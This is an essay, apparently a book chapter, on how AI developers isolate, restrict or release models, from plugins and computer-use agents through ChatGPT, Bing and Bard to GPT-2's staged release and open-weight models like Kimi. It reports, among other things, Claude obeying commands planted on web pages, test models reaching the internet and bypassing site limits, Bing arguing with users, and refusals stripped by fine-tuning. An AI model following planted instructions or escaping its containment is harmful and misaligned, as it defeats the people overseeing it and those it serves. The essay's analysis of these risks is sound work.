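A language model on its own can only produce text. OpenAI pointed out when it launched plugins that the text may contain useful instructions, but something else has to carry them out. Suppose an employee at a small firm spends an hour chasing unpaid invoices, including ten minutes writing the reminders. A model that can only write saves the firm at most those ten minutes. The other fifty go to finding out who has paid, sending the messages and recording the replies, and a model can do that work only with access to the firm's accounts and email.

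OpenAI expected access to tools to make a large difference. Its announcement cited a company working paper, which had found that language models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than models without them. Even read-only access to the web was valuable, because GPT-4 had no information about events after September 2021, and Mowshowitz wrote that he used rival products instead for many purposes.

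Some connections were much more useful than others. The programmer Willison (2023) noted a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said plugins did not yet have product-market fit, meaning there was not enough demand for them. Willison used the browser and the code interpreter every day but had not stuck with any outside company's plugin. The two tools he found most useful were the ones OpenAI had restricted. This counts against the old reply that an isolated AI would be "safe but useless", since a model with carefully limited connections was already useful. But customers who want a task finished will keep running into the limits, and a developer can charge more if it removes them.

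### Agents that click and type

Mowshowitz had wondered how long the read-only restriction would last. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that could operate a computer much as a person does. The model looks at screenshots, counts how many pixels it must move the cursor, and then clicks or types. In principle it can use any program on the machine without a special plugin, including a web browser, where it can fill in forms. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* said that because a vast amount of modern work happens on computers, a model that can use ordinary software has a huge range of possible applications.

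The model was not yet good at using computers. On OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, it scored 14.9%, compared with 7.7% for the next-best AI of its kind and roughly 70–75% for people. While staff were recording a demonstration, it stopped the task and opened photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

Anthropic used the model's modest abilities as an argument for releasing it. Under the company's safety rules, the model did not need protection against catastrophic misuse. Later models might, and being able to use computers could make them more dangerous. Anthropic thought it was probably better to introduce computer use early and learn from its problems than to add it for the first time to a model that posed much more serious risks. This is a good argument if developers are going to connect the later models anyway. Someone who assumed developers would be cautious would have expected them to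 leave those models unconnected, but Anthropic did not discuss that option.

Customers became responsible for much of the isolation. In its documentation for the Claude 4 models of 2025, Anthropic advised them to run the model with as few privileges as possible in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software keeps separated from the real one. It also advised them to withhold passwords from the model and let it visit only approved websites. Together these measures isolate the model fairly well, but they take extra work and make the assistant less useful. Someone who bought an agent to answer email, for example, will probably give it access to their email.

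By 2026 developers were selling such agents as ordinary business products. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Expands Claude Computer Use With Browser Access, Skills and File Storage* described Claude's new abilities mainly as an opportunity for firms that help other businesses deploy agents. Anthropic still warns in its current documentation, *Computer use tool*, that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds on a web page even when they conflict with the customer's instructions. Anthropic has trained the model to resist this and added further defences, but it tells customers to isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions.

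### Isolation during training and testing

A developer can isolate a model during training and testing, then sell it with internet access. Anthropic did this with the 2024 model, which learned to use a computer by practising on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. For safety reasons, Anthropic did not let it access the internet during this training, but customers could connect the finished version. Sherwood News pointed out this contrast.

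There are good reasons to be stricter before release, though this can look inconsistent. During reinforcement learning, a model tries many things nobody planned, and training strengthens whatever scores well, as in the Wikipedia example. This is also when the developer knows least about a new model. If the model learns bad habits in a closed environment, the developer can correct them before it affects anyone outside.

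In another forum debate about WebGPT, people disagreed about how much safety isolation provides. One critic, who described the project as roughly reinforcement learning on the internet, thought the model itself was harmless but objected to training AI where so many of its actions would have permanent effects. A participant who had advised the WebGPT team replied that web access was a minor danger compared with the other kinds of access an AI needs to be useful. He argued that a model clever enough to do serious harm through the web would probably find another way to do it, leaving people who trust in its isolation in a precarious position. He preferred a slightly less clever model with more freedom to act, because its failures would be small and instructive.

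Their disagreement depends largely on whether there will be a period when AI can do serious damage but can't yet escape from a well-built closed environment. If that period is long, isolation during training could prevent a disaster, and habitually connecting systems without care would be dangerous. If it is very short, isolation helps little. Both could accept that tests in isolation miss something. Heather Frase, who tested GPT-4's ability to help with crimes, told Murgia that operational testing is necessary because "things behave differently once they're actually in use in the real environment".

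Developers did not apply even this kind of isolation consistently. OpenAI trained WebGPT on the live web, and in the summer of 2026 some of its research still used tools that could reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that some of the systems OpenAI and Anthropic were testing that year reached the internet when they should not have.

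Both companies then tightened their isolation. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer and put more barriers between its riskier research and the internet, so that a single breach would not be enough to get through. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which helps explain why a developer might put off such measures. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that by October the company's most advanced models were training on a stored copy of the web. Campbell (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the decision followed a series of incidents. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations the same month, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal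 Tests*.

Nakano and colleagues had warned about live access during training almost five years earlier. OpenAI adopted the stricter practice only after things had gone wrong, much as Pinker's factory owners and carmakers had learned from accidents. The change applied to research and left the connected products in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different protections for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains models in closed environments during research, relies on alignment tests and close monitoring once its own staff are using them, and relies on safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour once the public is using them.

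## Restricted access, and the launch of chatbots to the public

For more than two years before ChatGPT, the developers of the leading language models didn't give most people access to them. OpenAI made programmers apply to use GPT-3, and Google demonstrated its chatbot LaMDA without letting the public use it. Someone could have cited these limits as evidence that developers would restrict access to powerful AI, but safety was only one reason for them, and some of the other reasons became much weaker once a rival had a popular chatbot.

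### GPT-3 and its waiting list

OpenAI launched GPT-3 in June 2020 as a private beta. OpenAI (2020) explained that it could not anticipate everything people might do with the model, so it would begin with selected partners such as Reddit, the study app Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI reviewed products built on GPT-3 before customers could release them to the public. Reviewers asked how risky the product was, who would use it, and how open-ended it was, since an application that produces unlimited text on any subject is easy to misuse. They looked more favorably on products in which a person checked the output.

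OpenAI had eventually published the weights of its earlier model, GPT-2, but it gave three reasons for selling access this time. The income would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. The waiting list cost OpenAI more than withholding the weights did, because it turned away paying customers. By September 2020 OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications.

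OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021. OpenAI (2021) said its progress with safeguards had made this possible, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter and monitoring for misuse. The company still reviewed applications before they went live and banned some uses, such as political campaigning. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3 by March 2021.

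OpenAI restricted access to its image generator DALL·E 2 in the same way, but kept the waiting list for about six months, compared with about seventeen for GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users had access in March 2022. By September the waiting list was gone and more than 1.5 million people were using the system. Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a waiting list.

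### Why Google kept LaMDA back

Google unveiled LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) in 2021 but gave consumers no access until August 2022, when it put a limited version in an app called AI Test Kitchen. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives Google's reasons, based on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta. A chatbot that gave a single answer in Google's name could make the company liable if the answer was harmful or plagiarised. Google also feared bad publicity, for instance if a model showed bias, and some employees were frustrated that new systems never became products as a result.

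CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief, told staff that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up and was therefore moving "more conservatively". Advertising, which had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before, was another consideration. Grant and Metz of The New York Times quoted a former Google employee who pointed out that people who get a perfect answer have no reason to click on an advertisement.

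Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until Google fired her over a paper criticising language models, thought Google had been slow because it had no business reason strong enough to justify risking its reputation. If she was right, the restriction would last only until a competitor gave Google such a reason. Fear of embarrassment is also a poor substitute for fear of danger, because a chatbot that quietly helps somebody plan a crime may never embarrass its maker, whereas one that insults its users will do so within hours.

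Other companies had already had poor results with public chatbots. Microsoft took down Tay within a day in 2016, after users prompted it to praise Hitler. Meta released BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT, and it attracted little attention. Although LeCun had said that engineers just don't build systems they find unsafe, he blamed Meta for being too careful about BlenderBot's content, saying, "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe."

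Google's caution led it to lose leading researchers as well as attention. Several left to found start-ups, including Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. His company, Character.AI, let anyone create a chatbot, and he found that engagement rose by more than 30% when the company first used feedback from its users.

### A chatbot in two weeks

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI executives told staff to get a chatbot ready for the public in two weeks. Kevin Roose described the decision in a New York Times column, reproduced in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023). The company had spent months testing GPT-4, a much better model, and planned to release it early in 2023. But some executives worried that a rival might upstage them by releasing a chatbot first, and they thought feedback on an older model would be useful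 for GPT-4. So staff updated an unreleased chatbot based on an improved version of GPT-3, and it went online for free on 30 November, thirteen days after the order.

OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" and said in the launch post that the model sometimes gave confident wrong answers and sometimes followed harmful instructions. A filter warned about or blocked some types of unsafe content, though OpenAI expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some that was safe. OpenAI had trained the model on human ratings of its answers, and said that this had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful output. The post did not describe any red-team exercise, but OpenAI invited users to report problems and offered up to $500 in credits for the best reports.

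Few people at OpenAI seem to have thought the launch was a major event. Willison (2023) quotes a press account saying that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Others bet on how many people would try the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people tried it within five days.

The launch is therefore weak evidence about how a developer treats a system it considers dangerous, because OpenAI did not consider ChatGPT dangerous. It is better evidence about how developers time releases. OpenAI's executives brought one forward because of what rivals might do, before any rival had acted.

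After two months, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to Roose's sources. A figure of 100 million users also circulated, but Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thought the lower number much more reliable because the higher one came from a firm that estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. Altman tried to calm things down by calling ChatGPT "incredibly limited" on Twitter and asking OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to delete a tweet saying it had reached two million users.

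### Google's code red

Google's management declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT. Grant and Metz reported in December 2022 that Google was moving teams from several departments, including research and Trust and Safety, to help develop and release AI products. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reported that within nine days Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had decided to prepare a series of AI products immediately. It also reported that shortly before Christmas the company's top lawyer, Kent Walker, made his staff rewrite their slides for a meeting of the executives who reviewed the safety of new products, because he needed to persuade those executives to give up their "customary caution".

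Google also created a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept, according to a Times report quoted in the forum post *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*. Altman tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models grew more powerful. He called Google's change a disappointing six-week development. Google was responding to a product that OpenAI had hurried out six weeks earlier.

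### Bing and Bard

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, presented a chatbot inside its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023. The company had done much more testing than OpenAI described for ChatGPT. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) reports that red-team work on the underlying model, GPT-4, began in the late summer of 2022. A second group attacked the finished search product in many rounds. Microsoft also had an AI play users in simulated conversations and had GPT-4 label the harmful replies, after checking that its labels agreed with human labels. At launch, Microsoft used a waiting list and required users to sign in.

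Some early users nevertheless found that the chatbot argued with them and made accusations. Newman's *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI* quotes one user, whom the chatbot accused of trying to deceive, confuse and annoy it. It said of itself, "I have been a good Bing." After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that conversations of fifteen or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied users' tone. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations, at one stage to six turns, and said that it intended to raise the limit. Fortune (2023) found that Bing now also declined questions it would have answered a week earlier.

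Picciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* excerpts an April 2023 Times article. The Times reported that ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had warned in internal documents, about ten months before Bard's release, that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. The article also quotes an email that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, sent in March. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later". He wrote that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks".

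Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's event. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, said that trusted testers would try it first and that it would use a small version of LaMDA, which could serve more people because it needed less computing power. Bard then made a factual error in a demonstration, and Google lost $100 billion in market value, Fortune reported. Investors were reacting to a mistake of the kind that Dean had worried about, but they were also nervous that Google was falling behind. Prakash (2023), in *Google's Cloud CEO hits back at A.I. competitors*, described leaked audio in which Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, reassured staff that this was only the "first minute of a new game".

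On 21 March Google opened a waiting list for Bard to the public. About 80,000 Google employees had helped test it, according to Fortune. Pichai warned staff in a memo that users would surprise them and that "things will go wrong". The Times reported that two employees whose job was to review Google's AI products had tried to stop the launch that month because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements.

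Both companies tested their chatbots and limited the first release, so neither abandoned caution altogether, but their reviewers had less power to delay a launch. Before ChatGPT, bad publicity had been enough reason for Google to leave a chatbot unreleased for more than a year. In March 2023, two reviewers who thought Bard was dangerous could not delay its release.

### What a developer keeps by running the model itself

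OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all kept the weights of these models, so they could still monitor how people used them and intervene. Microsoft shortened all Bing conversations within days, without users having to install anything. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described a more serious case, in which it worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI could not have done this if the hackers had been running their own copies of the models.

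However, the hackers had already used the models by then. OpenAI had asked companies building on GPT-3 what they wanted the model for before they used it, but it gave up the chance to do this with ChatGPT's users when it opened the chatbot to everybody. From then on, it mostly had to catch misuse as it happened or afterwards, among a very large number of conversations. If one visit in ten thousand led to something harmful, five million visits a day would produce 500 harmful conversations, far too many for a small team to find by reading. Automatic filters therefore have to catch most misuse, and Roose reported that users had already found ways around some of ChatGPT's safety features.

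The developer also keeps the power to withdraw the model, but may become less willing to use it. Microsoft had removed Tay in less than a day, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a tool for summarising scientific research, after three days in November 2022. Microsoft kept Bing online through its bad week. This was partly justified, because Tay had posted its abuse publicly on Twitter, while Bing misbehaved in individual conversations with people who had signed up for a preview. But Microsoft also had far more to lose by withdrawing Bing than it had with Tay. It was building OpenAI's technology into its office software, and by March its executives were measuring their lead over rivals in weeks.

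### OpenAI's case for small steps in public

OpenAI argued that releasing chatbots early was the cautious choice. Under a policy it calls *iterative deployment*, it releases successive models to the public so that developers and society can learn from each before the next. OpenAI explains the policy most fully in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

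OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it was very hard to plan for AI without using it. It argued that releasing weaker systems first would let people find the faults while the stakes were fairly low. This would also give lawmakers time to regulate, workers and businesses time to adapt, and the public time to form a view about what AI should be allowed to do. A developer that worked in secret until it had something extremely powerful would get only "one shot to get it right".

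The explainers described a careful developer as one that restricted access to its AI. According to OpenAI's theory, that developer is creating problems for later, because the AI will eventually be released into a world that has never dealt with anything like it.

Bing's first week offers the theory some support. Months of red-teaming had not prepared Microsoft for what happened in long conversations, and the company concluded that developing such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". But the fault appeared after about fifteen questions, so a tester could have found it in an afternoon by chatting for longer. The case is stronger evidence that Microsoft's tests were incomplete than that only the public could have completed them. Harms that depend on large numbers of people, such as schoolchildren handing in AI-written homework, are better examples because no laboratory could have observed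 them on a realistic scale.

OpenAI said it was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI and would act as if the risks were existential, meaning they threatened humanity's survival. It thought that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It also said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits, for example because deployment helped malicious people or accelerated an unsafe race.

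### Alexander's oil company

In his reply, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil publishing a wonderful statement on climate change. The company says it has listened to environmentalists and will do everything they ask as soon as climate change becomes a real threat. Until then, it will keep selling oil. An environmentalist might be touched, but then wonder who decides when the threat becomes real and whether the company will ever find it convenient to say so.

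Alexander admitted that OpenAI had a better excuse than an oil company, since each additional tonne of carbon does some damage, whereas a harmless chatbot may really be harmless. He objected that work on chatbots speeds up AI in general, which leaves fewer years for the people trying to make later systems safe. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031. Alexander thought this was something of an overreaction, but taken at face value it cut the time available from twenty years to eight.

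He also argued that OpenAI was not following its own theory. To let society adjust, a developer would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. ChatGPT had come out in late November, Bing followed in February, and GPT-4 was on its way. Researchers could barely begin to study a model in the few months between these launches. His objection therefore holds even if full adaptation is too strict a test, since no society finishes adapting to one technology before the next arrives.

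Alexander then tried to make better arguments on OpenAI's behalf. Perhaps a responsible company should race ahead now and use its lead to work on safety later, when there are dangerous systems to study. Perhaps rapid research now would use up the easy improvements, so that later progress would depend on huge computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. Or an early, limited disaster might frighten governments into acting. He doubted all three. OpenAI's leads had lasted only months, and the safety researchers he knew already had more than enough to study. The plans also required AI companies to start behaving responsibly just when their products were most valuable.

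Yet he ended by welcoming the document. He thought that critics could hold OpenAI to what it had written, and that a useful next step would be for the company to specify what would trigger its promises.

### Soares's comments on the draft

Altman had sent a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. Soares praised several passages, including the promise to treat the risks as existential, but he rejected the central argument. He expected AI to become much more capable suddenly at some point, even if companies had released their earlier products gradually. A long series of weak systems would then give developers little practice for handling the first one that could do irreparable harm. He suspected the argument was a rationalisation for carrying on with enjoyable work.

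Soares also questioned whether developers needed new models to learn from. They could study the inner workings of the ones they had, and he thought that if capabilities stopped advancing, there would be many years of safety work to catch up on. He found the promise to change course too vague to understand. In the published version, OpenAI specified that the change would concern "continuous deployment", but still named no test or threshold.

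Soares and Alexander made different objections. A developer could answer Alexander's by leaving longer gaps between releases, but that would not satisfy Soares, who doubted that experience with weak systems carries over to strong ones.

### How the dispute has aged

Alexander's doubt about keeping a lead has held up well. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* compared the competition to musical chairs because the lead had changed hands so often. The launch helped produce the race that OpenAI had listed among the possible harms of deployment. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* judges that the launch probably pushed other companies to deploy, and reports from inside Google strongly support this.

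OpenAI was right that the stakes were still fairly low, at least for the most severe dangers it tested for. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* stated that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, had so far been too weak to pose severe risks in areas like biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI expected this to change soon. The public releases up to then had therefore gone well in these areas largely because the models were weak, and had not really tested the safeguards. Soares's objection still applies, because experience with those models taught developers a good deal about misuse and awkward conversations but could not show whether their methods would control a system capable of irreparable harm.

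The evidence is mixed on whether society has had time to adjust. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the public has certainly become familiar with it, as OpenAI hoped. It is less clear whether laws and institutions have kept up, and OpenAI no longer relies on gradual release alone. It limited access to some of its strongest models in 2026, and in *Built for broad benefit*, published that year, it said it wanted the world to be able to slow frontier development together when necessary, so that safety work and society's defences could keep pace.

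## Refusing release, and models anyone can download

In February 2019, almost four years before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write several realistic paragraphs on nearly any subject. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. Researchers at the time normally published a model along with the paper describing it, and Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) called the decision an "unusual step".

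### Nine months with GPT-2

OpenAI chose a *staged release*, first publishing a version with 124 million parameters, then one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. (Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a model with more of them is usually more capable.) Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In August OpenAI said that misuse of the 774-million version, or a worrying finding by a research partner, could still change its plans for the largest one. At that point OpenAI could still have withheld the full model, but had no way to take back the three it had already published.

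Many AI researchers objected to the secrecy. Some thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to win publicity, and complained that nobody could check its results without the model. Others expected that withholding the model would achieve little, because any competent group could train its own copy. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so.

For a while, other developers held back too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI adopted staged releases. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his own version of GPT-2, then changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. But Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their version in late August. They argued that others could easily replicate their work, and that researchers needed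 such a model to learn how to counter machine-written text.

OpenAI reported its findings in November. When researchers at Cornell asked people how credible the model's text was, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to publish. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. But the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

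The critics could fairly say that the flood of fake news had not come. But OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as models became more reliable and coherent, so GPT-2's limited abilities may explain its good record better than anyone's restraint does. OpenAI also gave up little by withholding GPT-2, since no customers were waiting for it and other groups had released larger models before the nine months were over. OpenAI finished the staged release mainly to give later developers an example to learn from.

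### From LLaMA to Kimi

In February 2023, Meta tried a compromise, offering the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. Because Meta had given out the files instead of keeping the model on its own computers, anyone it approved could pass them on.

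In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and most businesses to use. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the AI industry, calls the largest Llama 2 model the first open model to approach the frontier. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists important open-weight releases from at least eight developers between February 2023 and August 2026.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model only four months earlier and had kept the weights secret.

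In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2. It had delayed the release to run more tests, and Altman noted that the weights could not be recalled once they were out. In one test, OpenAI's staff imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the larger gpt-oss model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. Two days after the gpt-oss release, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and did not release its weights. On a combined index of ability from the research group Epoch AI, gpt-oss scored about 141 and GPT-5 scored 150. Keeping GPT-5 closed is weak evidence of caution, because it was also the model OpenAI could charge more for.

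Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried more directly to reduce the danger of an open release. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model in October 2026 as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training in the later stages. Customers could use the model on Moonshot's own service immediately, but the company didn't publish the weights until 4 November. For about twelve days, Moonshot could watch how people used the model and could still decide to withhold the weights.

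During the extra training, K3.1 Pro had become steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced this skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then gave the model source code, a short hint, a working program such as the Linux kernel, and three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Kimi K3's score as 33.3%.

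So the model that anyone can download kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Removing a skill is a promising method because a user who wants the skill has to teach it to the model, whereas a user who strips out a model's habit of refusing gets the full skill back. But Moonshot removed only a small part of the skill.

The company defended the release by comparing it with other models. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By the company's own count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7%, and the best closed models scored higher still. By this standard, a developer may publish a very dangerous model as long as someone else has a more dangerous one, and each release helps to justify the next. The comparison with closed models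 also makes the release look safer than it is, because developers of closed models can monitor and block attackers who try to use them.

### How many months behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models trail closed ones. For each major open release, he took its score on an index of general ability and found the first publicly available closed model that had already matched it.

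| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind closed models at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because the lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar figure of four to six months for tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months for private tests. Developers can tune their models to public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests may measure the lag more accurately.

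The lag in hacking ability matters most for safety. In mid-2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a lag near the top of the newer range for GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

These estimates count from the day a closed model became available, and its developer may have had a stronger one in private for some time. Even so, a closed developer that withholds a dangerous model can expect open developers to publish a similar one within months. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would keep its first Mythos model from the general public because it was so good at finding software flaws. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the open Kimi model matched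 a Mythos model from June on three simulated networks.

### What a developer gives up

Microsoft corrected Bing for everyone within days. Moonshot cannot do the same with Kimi, because people who have downloaded the model can keep using it even if Moonshot publishes a safer version.

Safeguards are weaker too. Filters and staff monitor a hosted model, but a downloaded copy has only its own training to make it refuse harmful requests. An attacker can remove those refusals by fine-tuning the model, and sometimes would not need to. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when they asked it to.

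Forkast, a trade publication, noted that K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes and that people can run them on machines with no network connection. The file would fit on an ordinary external hard drive, although running a model that large takes far more expensive hardware. Running the model offline puts it outside its developer's control, whereas writers once imagined cutting an AI off from the network as a way to control it.

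A careful developer of an open model therefore has to predict what strangers will do with it for years after its release. They may train it further, as OpenAI's staff did with gpt-oss, or build better software around it. In Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier reported that the Czech company Aisle had used a smaller, cheaper model with more sophisticated surrounding software to reproduce Mythos's results in finding vulnerabilities. A model that passes every test at release may thus become more dangerous later, even if its weights stay the same.

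### The arithmetic of twenty-one teams

In Alexander's FAQ, twenty teams lock up their superintelligence and a slightly less responsible twenty-first does not. Simple arithmetic shows why he needed only a slight difference. Suppose 21 teams each have a dangerous model, and each withholds it with probability 0.95, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them withhold is

0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34.

Each of these teams would look trustworthy on its own, but there is a 66% chance that at least one will release its model. For a 95% chance that all 21 withhold their models, each team would have to be about 99.8% likely to withhold, which means roughly one release in 400 decisions.

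The same calculation applies to people who hold a secret file. If a company sends a model's weights to 1,000 researchers and each has a 99.9% chance of keeping them secret, the chance that nobody leaks them is about 37%.

The 5% chance of release need not come from carelessness. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), which considers cases where several people who all want the best result for everybody can each take an action that affects everybody. In one example, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

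The *unilateralist's curse* works through honest mistakes. Each team estimates the value of a release, counting benefits as positive and harms as negative, and releases its model if the estimate is above zero. Suppose there are 21 teams, the true value is −10, and the teams' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6. Each team has about a 5% chance of overestimating the value by more than 10 and so releasing its model. But whether any model is released depends only on the most optimistic estimate, so the chance of a release rises with the number of teams.

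Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement. Someone who is alone in wanting to publish should ask why nobody else has done it. If a release required a majority of the 21 teams, a mistaken release would require at least eleven of them to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about one in a billion. A rule that let any single team veto a release would instead block some good releases.

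Leahy did roughly what "The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends, while Gokaslan and Cohen acted alone. There is no sign that their release did any harm. This is compatible with the theory, since people who act alone will sometimes be right, even though they will act more often than they should.

### Teams that influence one another

Developers read the same research and often answer to the same governments, so they tend to become more or less careful together. The calculation instead treats their choices as independent. Suppose that half the time a public scare makes each team 99% likely to withhold, and that the rest of the time each is 91% likely to. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all 21 withhold rises from 34% to about 47%. If the teams always made the same choice, that chance would be 95%. Governments can cause such shifts. Shortly before Moonshot's announcement, according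 to Baptista, China proposed restricting exports of AI tools that find security flaws.

Differences between teams have the opposite effect. Suppose twenty teams each have a 99% chance of withholding, and one, which favours openness on principle, has a 20% chance. The average is again about 95%, but the chance that all of them withhold falls to 16%. This case probably describes open weights better, because several companies publish their best models as a matter of policy rather than by rare mistake.

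Once one team publishes a model, the others have less reason to withhold theirs, and competition can push all of them towards release at once. Every team also faces the choice again with each new model. The 34% figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. Even with these corrections, the least cautious developer decides for everybody unless something coordinates the developers' decisions.

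### The case for publishing weights

Many people who publish weights think release does more good than harm, and they have good reasons. The argument so far depends on the assumption that release is a mistake.

One argument for models anyone can download is that the people who hold them do not depend on a distant company's prices or rules. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. Krikorian points out that none of them could have rented these tools. If a few companies controlled all capable AI, they would also have a great deal of power over everyone who relied on it.

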